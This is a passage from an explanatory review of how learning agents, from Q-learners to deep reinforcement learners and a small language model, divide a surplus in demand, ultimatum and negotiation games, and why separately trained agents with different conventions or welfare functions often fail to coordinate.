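A planner can learn faster than a Q-learner by estimating how the partner behaves and calculating the best course of action. Guy and colleagues built one for the repeated demand game. It counts how often the partner makes each demand after each possible pair of demands in the previous round, and uses these counts to estimate the probability of each demand. It then works backwards through the next ten rounds to find the demand with the highest expected total reward.

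The reward for a round is (1 − w) times the money the player earns, minus w times the gap between the total demanded and the 10 crowns available, where w is a weight. At w = 0 the reward depends only on the player's own money, and at w = 1 it depends only on how close the total demanded is to 10 crowns. The gap term penalises waste but does not depend on who gets the money, unlike the fairness terms that some designers add to rewards.

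Guy and colleagues ran games of 60 rounds with 11 values of w, in five set-ups. In two of them, the planner faced a partner that followed a fixed rule modelled on human behaviour, raising its demand when money was left over and usually lowering it after a failure if it had asked for more than half. The other three matched two planners. The table gives averages over the weights, with total profit converted to efficiency:

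| Players | Learning | Success rate | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and rule-follower | None | 52% | 0.45 |
| Planner and rule-follower | Planner learns | 66% | 0.61 |
| Two planners | None | 77% | 0.73 |
| Two planners | Both learn | 92% | 0.89 |
| Two planners | Both learn, after 30 practice rounds | 97% | 0.94 |

The rise from 0.73 to 0.89 is the clearest evidence that learning helps, because those two set-ups differ only in whether the planners update their models. Most of that improvement came when both weights were 0.5 or less. When both weights were 0.5 or more, planners that learned nothing already succeeded in every round, so a reward for avoiding waste can partly replace a good model of the partner. Even after practice, the success rate was only 52% under the worst combination of weights.

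The splits were fairly even. In the set-up with practice rounds, no player earned more than 328 of the 600 crowns on offer, about 55%. But the two planners used the same program and started with both players' previous demands set at 3, so very little could have given one of them an advantage.

When the planner couldn't learn, its rule-following partner averaged 142 crowns to the planner's 131. Guy and colleagues suggest this was because the planner had to adapt to a partner that did not adapt in return. When the planner could learn, the gap narrowed, with the partner averaging 185 and the planner 181. A flexible player can therefore raise the total and still get the smaller share.

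### Unequal partners in a market

Partners often start from unequal positions, which makes it unclear what division would be fair or stable. Martin, Normann and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion*, using Q-learners to run two competing firms. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price is 91 minus their total output. The firms earn more if both limit output, but each could then earn even more by raising its own. Learning to limit output without communicating is tacit collusion, and the firms must also divide the gains from it.

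Martin and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of seven pairs of production costs, ranging from 19 per unit for both firms to 1 for one firm and 37 for the other. Each learner could see both firms' last outputs, chose among 16 quantities and had a discount factor of 0.95. Each simulation stopped when neither learner had changed its best action in any situation for 100,000 rounds.

With equal costs, the firms would earn 1,152 in total under ordinary competition and could earn at most 1,296. The learners earned about 1,275, achieving 85% of the possible gain. In most of the cases with unequal costs, average profits were also well above the competitive level and close to the efficient frontier, the set of outcomes at which neither firm can earn more unless the other earns less. Martin and colleagues describe both firms as gaining in every case, but in the most unequal case the learners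 earned about 1,800 in total, the same as under competition, so both firms could have gained only slightly, if at all.

To see how the firms divided the gains, Martin and colleagues compared the results with several theoretical benchmarks. One of these, equal relative gains, gives each firm the same percentage increase over its fallback, meaning what it would earn if cooperation failed. A firm's fallback can be its competitive profit, or the most it could earn if its rival flooded the market. With costs of 10 and 28, the second definition gives fallbacks of 324 and 81, so the cheaper producer should earn four times as much as the other. Taking square roots of the average squared errors gives a typical error for each benchmark's prediction of total profit:

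| Benchmark | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Equal relative gains, flooded-market fallback | 26 |
| Gains in proportion to each firm's largest possible gain, competitive fallback | 29 |
| Equal relative gains, competitive fallback | 67 |
| Ordinary competition | 89 |
| Taking turns as the only producer | 203 |
| Largest joint profit | 204 |
| Equal profits | 382 |

Equal relative gains probably fits well because it reflects what each firm could earn if the other did not hold back. Equal profits would not account for the lower-cost firm's much stronger fallback. The largest joint profit would require the higher-cost firm to shut down, and the firms have no way to pay it for doing so. But the second-best formula fits nearly as well, and the learners never calculate any of these formulas. The comparison also uses averages over 1,000 runs, which can hide differences between pairs. When costs differ,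 the frontier bows inward, so the average of several different outcomes can lie on it even if each outcome lies below it.

When Martin and colleagues removed the learners' memory, profits fell to about the competitive level. They also forced one firm to make its most profitable one-round deviation and then let both learners respond for 40 rounds. Neither firm gained from deviating in more than 60% of runs, but at least one did in the rest, so many pairs had not reached a stable agreement.

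The result applies only partly to demand games. Firms that produce too much still earn something, while players who demand too much in divide-the-dollar get nothing. An exact split is also an equilibrium of a single round, so players don't need memory to sustain it. And because both failure payoffs in divide-the-dollar are zero, a percentage gain over them is undefined. The market study is more relevant to demand games with unequal, positive failure payoffs, where it suggests that the player with the higher failure payoff would get more.

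### Minimising regret

Regret is the difference between what a learner earned and what it would have earned by making the single best demand in every round, with its partner's demands unchanged. A no-regret rule guarantees that average regret per round shrinks towards zero. This rules out the cycles described earlier. In the pattern of two rounds at 0.4 and one at 0.6, each player averages 0.27 but would have averaged 0.4 by always demanding 0.4.

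Minimising regret doesn't rule out unequal conventions. A player who gets 1/3 every round while the partner demands 2/3 has no regret, because any higher demand would have earned nothing. Regret is calculated with the partner's past demands held fixed, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the partner would have backed down.

General guarantees for such rules apply to the whole record of play. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* that if players switch actions with probabilities proportional to their regrets, the frequencies of their joint actions converge to the set of correlated equilibria. That set includes every exact split as well as taking turns, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the players' current behaviour ever settles down.

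Kamp, Liebman and Fish (2025), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of No-Regret Learning for Equilibria in Bargaining Games*, proved a stronger result for an ultimatum game like Roth and Erev's, in which the responder sets its minimum without seeing the offer. Their learners use Follow-the-Regularized-Leader, which chooses in each round the mix of actions that would have earned the most so far, after subtracting a penalty for moving away from a reference point. This requires knowing what every action would have earned, which is much more information than a Roth–Erev learner gets. Kamp and colleagues showed that with reference points of zero, the players' current strategies get arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium and stay there, whatever strategies they start with.

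The proof tracks the highest minimum that the responder still sets with some probability. Suppose offers are multiples of 0.1 and this minimum is 0.5. The responder always accepts an offer of 0.5, which leaves the proposer 0.5. An offer of 0.4 would leave the proposer 0.6, but it fails whenever the responder insists on 0.5. So offering 0.5 is better for the proposer if the responder insists on 0.5 more than a sixth of the time. The responder becomes less likely to insist on 0.5 whenever the proposer still makes lower offers. Either the proposer settles on 0.5 first, or the probability that the responder insists on it falls below a sixth and the highest minimum eventually drops. The highest minimum can never rise again, so the process must stop.

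The final split depends on the starting conditions. Across the simulations of Kamp and colleagues, the responder's final share ranged from 0.05 to 0.8. It ranged from 0.13 to 0.33 when the surplus was divided into 30 increments, the learning speed was 0.5 and the reference points were zero. Responders got more than half in most runs only in experiments where the proposer's reference point was an offer above half. The theoretical upper limit on learning time is extremely large, but every simulation of this game finished within 8,000 steps.

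Kamp and colleagues also simulated a game with a second round, in which the responder can reject the offer and make a counter-offer over a smaller surplus. The learners again settled near equilibria, and some developed threats. For example, some responders would reject any offer below the one they were getting and make a counter-offer that was their best reply to the proposer's strategy. The responder's highest share was smaller when delay destroyed more of the surplus.

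The convergence proof doesn't apply directly to demand games, because it relies on responders losing nothing when they lower the minimum they will accept. The warning about inequality still applies, because neither player has any regret at an exact split, however unequal it is.

### Holding out for half

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues found much fairer results in the ultimatum game in *Decoding fairness* (2024), without adding fairness to the reward. Their two Q-learners take turns as proposer and responder, and each keeps a separate table for each role. Offers and minimum acceptable offers can be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 in the main experiment, and each learner sees the previous round's offer and minimum.

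When the learning rate was low and the discount factor high, nearly all offers and minimums ended up at 0.5. Zheng and colleagues describe these learners as valuing both past experience and future rewards. When the learning rate was high or the discount factor low, the low option usually took over. For example, with both set to 0.1, the learners settled on 0.3, because responders had no reason to give up a deal now for a better one later.

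In the first 60,000 or so rounds of learning, combinations that led to failed deals disappeared, along with the overgenerous offers. Each pair then moved towards one of two stable outcomes. A responder who had been accepting 0.3 would sometimes insist on 0.5, and the deal would fail. Some proposers then raised their offer, and the pair stayed at 0.5. In other pairs, the responder gave up first and the pair stayed at 0.3.

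A rough calculation suggests why players so often settle on an even split. Suppose that the roles are fixed and both players have a discount factor of 0.9. The responder does better by holding out for 0.5 than by accepting 0.3 for ever, provided that no more than four rounds fail first. The proposer does better by holding out for 0.7 than by settling for 0.5 only if no more than three fail. If the low offer is 0.1, these limits rise to 15 rounds for the responder and five for the proposer. If it is 0.45, neither player can gain by enduring even one failed round. In Zheng and colleagues' results, fair options were likewise more common when the low option was lower. They almost completely took over when it was 0.1, made up about 80% of choices when it was 0.25, and were about as common as low ones when it was 0.45.

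Other work also supports the idea that reacting to the last round can protect fair play. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) analysed evolving populations with only a high and a low offer. Fair behaviour can't resist invasion by unfair types in a single round, but it can in repeated play, for example when proposers match the responder's previous demand. A responder who demands little then receives a low offer in the next round. The *Brief review* describes another study, in which Q-learners on a grid chose whether to raise, lower or keep their current offers and minimums. They ended up fairer than players who imitated successful neighbours, and again they were generally fairer when they gave weight to past experience and future rewards.

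These results depend heavily on the settings. Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement learners in general are sensitive to such choices and can settle on poor strategies without any visible sign. The learners in Zheng and colleagues' study also choose from a few widely spaced demands. A responder who wants more than 0.3 has to ask for 0.5 or 0.8, so the experiment can't show whether learners would stop at 0.4 if it were available.

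The reasoning about holding out does apply to demand games. With a discount factor of 0.9, a player who gets 1/3 is better off holding out for 1/2 even if it takes three failed rounds, while a player holding out for 2/3 instead of accepting 1/2 is better off only if it takes at most two. The poorer player can hold out longer because moving from 1/3 to 1/2 raises its income by half, while moving from 1/2 to 2/3 raises the other player's by only a third. But this helps only a learner that looks far enough ahead and keeps trying higher demands long enough to discover that its partner will lower its own.

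## What do deep reinforcement learners do when they are trained together?

Deep reinforcement learners use a neural network where simpler learners use a table or a list of weights. When two or three of them train together, they often split the surplus roughly equally if they can see each other's proposals and none of them is guaranteed the final move. The outcome changes when designers fix a deadline, hide the offers or make one learner more cautious. Most of this evidence comes from early studies with small networks, and very little comes from games with simultaneous demands.

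### What changes with a neural network

A table needs an entry for every situation, which soon becomes impractical. Even a 4-by-4 grid has about 43 million patterns if each cell is unclaimed or belongs to one of two players. A neural network instead calculates a value or a probability for each action from a description of the situation, using numbers adjusted during training. Similar situations tend to give similar results, so the learner can handle patterns it has never encountered. Players can therefore make their demands over many moves, each responding to what the other has claimed so far.

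Each learner's partner keeps changing during training, as it does when simpler learners play each other. *Fair Collaborative Vehicle Routing* (Mak, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem, known as non-stationarity, as a key challenge. Many deep learners also store past games and train on samples from them, so they keep learning from demands their partner no longer makes. Suppose a learner has stored 10,000 rounds of a demand game. Its partner demanded 1/3 in the first 9,000 and has demanded 1/2 since then. In the stored data, a demand of 2/3 is compatible with 90% of the partner's demands and seems to earn 0.6 on average. It therefore looks better than a demand of 1/2, even though it now earns nothing.

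### Claiming cells on a grid

The closest deep-learning counterpart of a demand game is divide-the-grid, from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Bargaining under Risk and Asymmetric Information* (Schmid, Belzner and colleagues, 2020). Two agents move around a grid, and each claims the cells it steps on. After a fixed number of steps, each agent's reward is the fraction of the grid it has claimed. If either agent steps on a cell the other has claimed, the game ends at once and both get −1.

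As in a demand game, each agent chooses its own share, incompatible claims hurt both agents, and neither gets what is left unclaimed. In most other deep-learning studies of bargaining, one agent makes an offer and the other gets the remainder by accepting it, so nothing can go unclaimed.

But the claims are visible, and the agents build them up step by step. An agent that reaches a cell first has committed to it, and the other can only go around it or ruin the game for both. The agents can also clash over one cell while half the grid is still free. Since each agent can claim at most one new cell per step, two agents that keep claiming at the same speed hold the same number of cells. These rules therefore favour equal shares more than the rules of divide-the-dollar do.

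Each agent learned independently with a Categorical deep Q-network (DQN). A DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, and the categorical version estimates the probability of each possible total reward as well as the average. Schmid and colleagues used these estimates to build cautious agents. Instead of picking the action with the highest average reward, these agents picked the one with the highest average over its worst outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. They averaged over the worst 20% of outcomes when a setting called α was 0.8, and over the worst 5% when it was 0.95. All agents still made some moves at random to explore.

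Schmid and colleagues found that after 120,000 games, an agent got a smaller share when it was more risk-averse and a larger share when its opponent was more risk-averse. They chart the average shares over the last 500 games without giving figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

The direction of this effect agrees with Nash's bargaining theory. In Garrido-Merchán's example, a risk-neutral player values a share x at x, and a risk-averse player values the remaining share at √(1 − x). The Nash solution maximises the product x√(1 − x), which gives the risk-neutral player two thirds.

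Learners reach this result in a different way, which is easier to see with a calculation for an ordinary demand game. Suppose a learner receives −1 when bargaining fails, and its partner demands 0.5 in 95% of rounds. In the other 5%, the partner explores, choosing with equal probability among 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.

| Demand | Average reward | Average over the worst 5% of rounds |
|---|---|---|
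| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | −0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | −0.17 |
| 0.6 | −0.96 | −1.00 |

A learner that chooses by its average payoff demands 0.5. One that chooses by its worst 5% of rounds demands 0.1, even though its partner almost always demands 0.5 or less. The partner can then learn to demand more, which gives the cautious learner more reason to keep its demand low. Mild caution makes no difference, since a learner that chooses by its worst half of rounds still demands 0.5. If the partner never explored, there would be no risk to avoid, and even the learner that chooses by its worst 5% of rounds would demand 0.5. This type of risk aversion lowers demands because the partner is unpredictable, and some of that unpredictability comes from the training method.

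Schmid and colleagues also had a buyer and a seller learn to agree on a price. The seller sets the lowest price it will accept and the buyer the highest it will pay, and the deal fails if the seller's price is higher. Only the seller knows whether the item is high or low quality. Over 12 runs, deals were least common when the two qualities were about equally likely. A buyer that can't tell them apart tends to bid too little for a high-quality item, so a trade that would benefit both can fail. Demand games usually lack this source of failure because both players know the size of the surplus.

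### Bargaining by offer and counter-offer

In most deep-learning studies of division, the agents take turns making offers. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) gave two agents a random pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries to divide. Each agent had a private value for each item. Either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal, and both got nothing if they ran out of turns.

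The agents learned by REINFORCE, which, like Roth–Erev learning, makes rewarded actions more likely. Unlike Roth–Erev learning, it also makes an action less likely if the result was worse than the recent average, and its adjustments don't automatically shrink as rewards accumulate. When the agents could see each other's proposals, they learned to divide the items fairly evenly. Each got more than half of the value it placed on the whole pool, which is possible because they valued the items differently. They also compromised. On a scale from 0 to 1, one ended up 0.24 below its opening proposal and the other 0.18 below.

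Cao and colleagues then hid the proposals and let the agents exchange only non-binding strings of arbitrary symbols. Selfish agents did not learn to use the symbols. They proposed taking everything on every turn, and the one that got everything kept changing during training. An agent that cannot see a proposal cannot reject only the greedy ones, so the proposer has little reason to ask for less. Players in a demand game can't see their partner's current demand either, but there a greedy demand fails unless the partner asks for very little.

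*Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020) found that refusals could make offers fairer. One network made offers on three issues and another decided whether to accept. One player valued the issues at 1, 2 and 3 points, and the other valued them at 3, 2 and 1. They could get 4 points each if each took their favourite issue and they split the middle one. If they missed the deadline, both got −1.

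At first the accepting network accepted whatever it was offered. After about 1,600 rounds of training it started letting negotiations fail, and both networks' rewards fell to −1. The offering network then conceded more. Chang calls this a non-credible threat, because a rational player would not carry it out. But a learner can also cause failures by accident while exploring, and the offers would change in the same way. Chang studied only one pair of preferences, so it is hard to tell how common the pattern is.

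### Sharing gains among three agents

The study by Mak and colleagues gives stronger evidence that refusals push proposers towards equal shares. It involves three delivery companies that can save money by pooling their routes. In each round, a randomly chosen company proposes which companies should work together and how to divide the saving. If any company in the proposed group refuses, another round begins and rewards shrink by 5%.

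Mak and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can change an agent's behaviour. In roughly the first 300 rounds of training, proposers tried to keep up to 90% of the saving. Responders learned to refuse and wait for a chance to propose, and proposers then offered more. By the end of training, the agents shared the saving about equally and agreed after an average of 1.03 rounds of bargaining.

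Refusing a low offer works because the responder can expect more in the next round. If the three agents behave alike and always form one group, each can expect a third of the saving in that round, worth about 0.317 after the 5% reduction, so a responder should refuse anything less. The proposer therefore has to give each of the other two 0.317 and can keep about 0.367. In a demand game, a player who gets nothing has no guaranteed turn as proposer, so the pressure towards equality is weaker.

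The agents also had to choose their partners, and they proposed the group that was best for themselves 77% of the time. On average, the groups they chose produced savings 3.9% below the best available. A simple program that always proposed an equal split among all three was right 62% of the time, and its savings were 8% below the best. Mak and colleagues helped the agents by first training their networks to predict the value of cooperation from a million examples.

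With three agents, shares can also depend on who else is available. Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) built a grid game for *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* in which agents gather on coloured patches and each demands a share of the reward. A team forms when the agents on a patch have enough resources between them and their demands add up to no more than one unit of reward. This is close to a Nash demand game, except that agents can revise demands that add up to too much.

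The resulting shares roughly matched the Shapley value, a standard measure of bargaining power. If agents join a team one at a time, an agent's Shapley value here is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which that agent makes the team strong enough. In a parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 seats and a majority of 50, all three parties have equal power because any two can govern. With only two agents, both of them needed, each completes the team in half of the orders, so the predicted split is equal however unequal their resources are.

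### The game or the algorithm?

Cao and colleagues changed the deadline but kept the learning method the same, which gives the clearest evidence that a rule of the game shapes the outcome. When negotiations always ended after ten turns, the first agent could wait until turn 9 and ask for nearly everything, so the other agent had to accept the little that was left or get nothing. With both channels open, the agents used nearly all ten turns and got 76% of the highest possible joint reward. When the limit was a random number between 4 and 10, they agreed after 3.4 turns on average and got 87%.

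In a game of alternating offers with no deadline, theory predicts that the advantage depends on patience. *Information Bargaining* (2025) restates a result by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which the first proposer gets

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂),

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the two players' discount factors. If both are 0.5, the first proposer gets 67%, but if both are 0.95, it gets only 51%. Unequal patience matters more. A first proposer with a factor of 0.95 gets 69% against a partner with 0.90, and with the factors reversed it gets 34%.

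Designers often choose the discount factor for technical reasons, and Mak and colleagues chose theirs partly to make learning less noisy. If two companies chose different values, they might unintentionally give one company's agent more bargaining power. When Mak and colleagues raised the factor from 0.95 to 1 for all three agents, the shares stayed roughly equal, but the agents found the right group only 68% of the time. This suggests that the equal split came mainly from the rules of the game, while the choice of partners depended more on the learning settings.

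A penalty of −1 for incompatible demands discourages high demands much more than a reward of zero does. In the three-demand game, the penalty raises the threshold at which a demand of 2/3 beats the safe demand of 1/3. With a reward of zero, the higher demand must be compatible with the other player's demand more than 50% of the time, and with the penalty, more than 80%. For a demand of 1/2, the thresholds are 67% and 89%. If players may demand nothing, the penalty also removes the equilibrium in which both demand everything, because getting zero is better than failing. Schmid and Chang both used −1, so their agents had more reason to be cautious than players of divide-the-dollar.

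Chang compared three exploration methods, each of which drew random offers around the network's current choice in a different way. Against a scripted opponent that conceded steadily, the agents averaged 5.1 out of a possible 6 points with a distribution that produced occasional extreme offers, 5.0 with a normal distribution and 3.6 with one that stayed widely spread. Too much variation leads to accidental failures, but a learner can get trapped in a mediocre strategy if its offers vary too little. The exploration method can therefore affect an agent's share, even though it is a technical choice unrelated to fairness.

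**Shared networks.** In Freeborn's simulations, a shared pool of weights removed most of the inequality but little of the waste. A network that plays both sides should have a similar effect if its input doesn't show which side it is playing, because it then treats both players alike. If its input includes the player's position or turn, it can learn to demand 2/3 on one side and 1/3 on the other. The three agents in Mak and colleagues' study could behave differently because they shared only a critic, a network that predicts rewards during training and doesn't choose actions. Neither that study nor Schmid, Cao and Chang's compared shared and separate networks, so the effect on deep learners' splits remains untested.

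### More recent training studies

Newer studies have mostly changed the learning method or used division games to test general techniques. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), two agents negotiate over items whose values are public. Ordinary PPO agents both tried to take as much as possible and did worse than if each had taken the items it valued more. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards did well with each other, but selfish PPO agents exploited them. The study's own method solved the problem, so the game does not make an inefficient division inevitable.

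Other researchers use bargaining to test methods that search for equilibria. In *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (2025), each player has a private outside offer to fall back on. The game in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has five to seven items of three types and lasts up to ten turns. Finding an equilibrium is useful in such games, but in divide-the-dollar it would do little to predict the split, because every exact split is an equilibrium.

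Researchers now also train language models this way, though they often train only one side of the bargain. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a proposer to divide a pool of money over several turns. The reward is 0 for no deal, 1 for an equal split and 2 for getting everything, so it rises steadily with the proposer's share, with no bonus for fairness.

*Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, 2026) uses a true demand game with four rounds, in which two players divide 10 units and get nothing if their demands add up to more than is available. The researchers trained a small Qwen model first on examples of good play and then by reinforcement learning, with penalties for being exploited, for harmful collusion and for failed deals. The model's average payoff rose from 1.08 to 2.17, and the advantage that aggressive opponents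 had over it fell from 1.5 to zero, but its penalty for failed deals fell only from 0.70 to 0.60. The opponents followed fixed scripts, so the model never faced an opponent that was also learning, and the experiment doesn't show what two such models would settle on together.

### How much do splits vary between training runs?

Because opposite unequal splits cancel out in an average, only the spread across runs with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) can show whether pairs of learners split equally or settle on arbitrary conventions. Few studies report it:

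| Study | Runs behind the reported shares | Spread of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Schmid and colleagues, grid game | Not stated | Not reported |
| Cao and colleagues | 20 | Confidence bands around each agent's average |
| Chang | Not stated | Not reported |
| Mak and colleagues | 10 | Bands of two standard deviations around one agent's proposals |

The most informative results come from Cao and colleagues, whose confidence bands are too narrow to see on the chart when proposals are visible. If half of the 20 runs had ended at 70–30 and half at 30–70, a 95% band would have extended about 9 percentage points either side of the average. Their agents therefore probably reached similar splits in every run, but they did so by exchanging visible offers. The grid game is closer to a demand game, but Schmid and colleagues give only averages for it, so their results can't show whether individual pairs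 divided the grid equally.

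## What happens when separately trained agents meet?

Agents that divide a surplus perfectly with their training partners can waste much of it with agents trained separately, usually because different training runs settled on different conventions, each of which works only if both players follow it. Experiments have found small losses in games with one obvious way to cooperate and large losses in games with several reasonable outcomes, as in many demand games.

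### A pool of training runs

Suppose a developer trains many pairs of agents on the three-demand game. Half the pairs settle on the equal split, a quarter give player 1 the 2/3 share, and a quarter give it to player 2. Every pair has an efficiency of 1 in self-play.

When player 1 from one randomly chosen run plays player 2 from another randomly chosen run, each player demands 1/2 with probability 1/2, 1/3 with probability 1/4, and 2/3 with probability 1/4.

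| Demands | Probability | Surplus received | Contribution to efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1/2 | 4/16 | 1 | 0.250 |
| One 2/3, the other 1/3 | 2/16 | 1 | 0.125 |
| One 1/2, the other 1/3 | 4/16 | 5/6 | 0.208 |
| Both 1/3 | 1/16 | 2/3 | 0.042 |
| One 1/2, the other 2/3 | 4/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Both 2/3 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| **All pairs** | **1** | | **0.625** |

The last two combinations fail, so 5/16 of the new pairs, or 31.25%, get nothing. On average the players share 62.5% of the surplus. Over-demanding accounts for 31.25 percentage points of the loss and under-claiming for the other 6.25.

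The agents that earn the most with their training partners earn the least when paired with separately trained agents. An agent that demands 2/3 of the surplus succeeds only when it meets one that demands 1/3, so it averages 0.17. Agents that demand 1/3 average 0.33, and those that demand 1/2 average 0.375.

A training method that produces more equal splits can make new pairs fail more often. If no run ended at the equal split and half ended at each unequal one, a quarter of new pairs would fail. If a third of runs ended at each of the three splits, a third of new pairs would fail. As long as the two unequal splits are equally common, the failure rate drops below 10% only when about nine runs in ten reach the equal split. But if every run gave player 1 the 2/3 share, no new pair would fail. Efficiency therefore depends on agreement between runs, which self-play scores don't measure.

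### When developers disagree about what is fair

The conventions in this example differ only by luck, but they can also differ because the developers wanted different things. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) considered companies that train negotiating systems separately and release them without coordinating. Each company might train its system to maximise a different welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes for the players jointly. Stastny and colleagues call it "normative disagreement" when the agents' welfare functions are inconsistent.

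Their simplest example is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game also known as Battle of the Sexes. Two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Player 1's payoff comes first:

| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Going to either concert together is an equilibrium. A developer who wants the largest total payoff would choose Bach, where the total is 5 rather than 4. One who wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible would choose Stravinsky, where that player gets 2 rather than 1. Nash's product of gains is 4 for either concert, but it rises to 4.5 if the players alternate and average 3 and 1.5. All three answers are defensible, so two careful developers could easily choose differently, and their agents would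 then go to different concerts and get nothing.

A symmetric game leaves less room for this. Suppose the players earn 3 and 2 if they meet at one concert, and 2 and 3 if they meet at the other. An impartial welfare function, one that gives the same result if the players swap places, must rank the two concerts equally. The natural compromise is to toss a coin that both players can see, which gives each of them 2.5 on average. Without a shared coin, players who agree on what is fair can't always carry it out. In the symmetric equilibrium, each chooses its own favourite 60% of the time, so they meet in only 48% of rounds and earn an average of 1.2 each.

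Divide-the-dollar is easier still, because agents can split the dollar equally without tossing a coin. An equal split maximises both Nash's product and the smaller payoff. But every exact split has the same total payoff of 1, so agents trained only to maximise the total could settle on different splits in different runs.

The disagreement returns if the players value the surplus differently. In the earlier example, where each unit is worth twice as much to player 1 as to player 2, equal gains give player 1 only a third of the units. If each player learned the principle that favours it, player 1 would demand 1/2 under equal shares, player 2 would demand 2/3 under equal gains, and both would get nothing. If each learned the principle that favours the other, they would demand 1/3 and 1/2, leaving only a sixth of the surplus unclaimed.

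### Two algorithms and four games

To see how often such failures happen, Stastny and colleagues used two algorithms that earlier researchers had designed to produce cooperation. One is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). An ordinary learner changes its policy in whatever direction raises its own reward, treating its partner's policy as fixed. A LOLA learner also considers how its own change will affect what the partner learns next. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ are the players' long-run rewards, player 1 changes θ₁ in proportion to

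∇θ₁V₁ + η (∇θ₂V₁)ᵀ ∇θ₁∇θ₂V₂.

The term before the plus sign is the ordinary update. In the term after it, ∇θ₂V₁ measures how player 1's reward depends on player 2's policy, and ∇θ₁∇θ₂V₂ measures how player 1's policy affects the direction in which player 2 learns. η sets the weight given to this influence. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA can learn tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's previous move.

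The other algorithm, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, requires an explicit welfare function. It trains a cooperative policy that maximises that function and a punishment policy that minimises the partner's reward. During play, it compares the partner's reward with what the partner would have earned by cooperating, and punishes the partner if it detects defection. Stastny and colleagues trained some of these agents on the sum of the two players' rewards (the utilitarian function) and others on an inequity-averse function, which subtracts a penalty for the gap between the players' recent rewards.

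They tested both algorithms on two bargaining problems and two social dilemmas, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses 2. The obvious way to cooperate is therefore for each to collect only its own colour.

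The bargaining problems were the repeated asymmetric concert game and an asymmetric version of the Coin Game. In this version of the Coin Game, the players can pick up a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together. They get the highest total reward by always doing so, but one player gains more from it. The other coin on the grid is a "disagreement coin", which only the player of the same colour can take. An inequity-averse agent does not punish the player who gains less for taking some of these coins.

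Since the games have different payoffs, Stastny and colleagues put the results on a common scale. For each welfare function w used in a game, they calculated

(w of the outcome − w of failure) / (highest possible w − w of failure)

and kept the largest result. Any outcome that is best under at least one of the functions scores 1. In the concert game, meeting at Bach scores 1 on total payoff. Meeting at Stravinsky scores only 0.8 on that measure, but scores 1 under a function that penalises inequality heavily enough. Going to different concerts scores 0. The scale therefore measures whether the agents cooperated, and not who gained more.

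### Social dilemmas and bargaining problems

In the two social dilemmas, separately trained agents usually still cooperated. In the bargaining problems, scores fell slightly when the agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones.

An early version of the work gives exact payoffs for the concert game. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft from March 2021, trained 40 pairs with each method and reported these averages per round:

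| Agents | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, same run | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, different runs | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Both utilitarian, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both utilitarian, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both inequity-averse, same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both inequity-averse, different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One utilitarian, one inequity-averse | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The LOLA training runs resemble the pool of runs in the three-demand example. Most pairs learned to always choose Bach, always choose Stravinsky, or alternate between the two. Pairing agents from different runs cut the total payoff from 4.03 to 2.00.

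When the tit-for-tat agents shared a welfare function, training them separately reduced their total payoff by at most 3%. When their functions differed, they lost all of it, because each kept going to its own concert. The algorithm did not treat the partner's choice as defection, but it could not adapt to it. In the asymmetric Coin Game, it wrongly punished partners that were only following a different impartial welfare function.

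Some choices in the experiments affect how far these results apply. In the concert game, utilitarian training sometimes produced the inequity-averse outcome, and Stastny and colleagues discarded those runs. Without this check, a developer would see more failures between agents that supposedly had the same aim. In the asymmetric Coin Game, nearly all the LOLA agents learned fairly equal outcomes, so labelling some of them utilitarian gave only a weak test of disagreement. Two players who defer to each other in the concert game get nothing, whereas two low demands in a demand game still succeed, so the concert game is harsher in that respect.

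### Policies that can switch

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose giving an agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. The agent starts with one function from the set and draws again if its partner seems to be following a different acceptable function. It punishes its partner only if no acceptable function explains what the partner did.

In the concert game, this failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common. The asymmetric Coin Game gave less tidy results, shown here as scores on the common scale:

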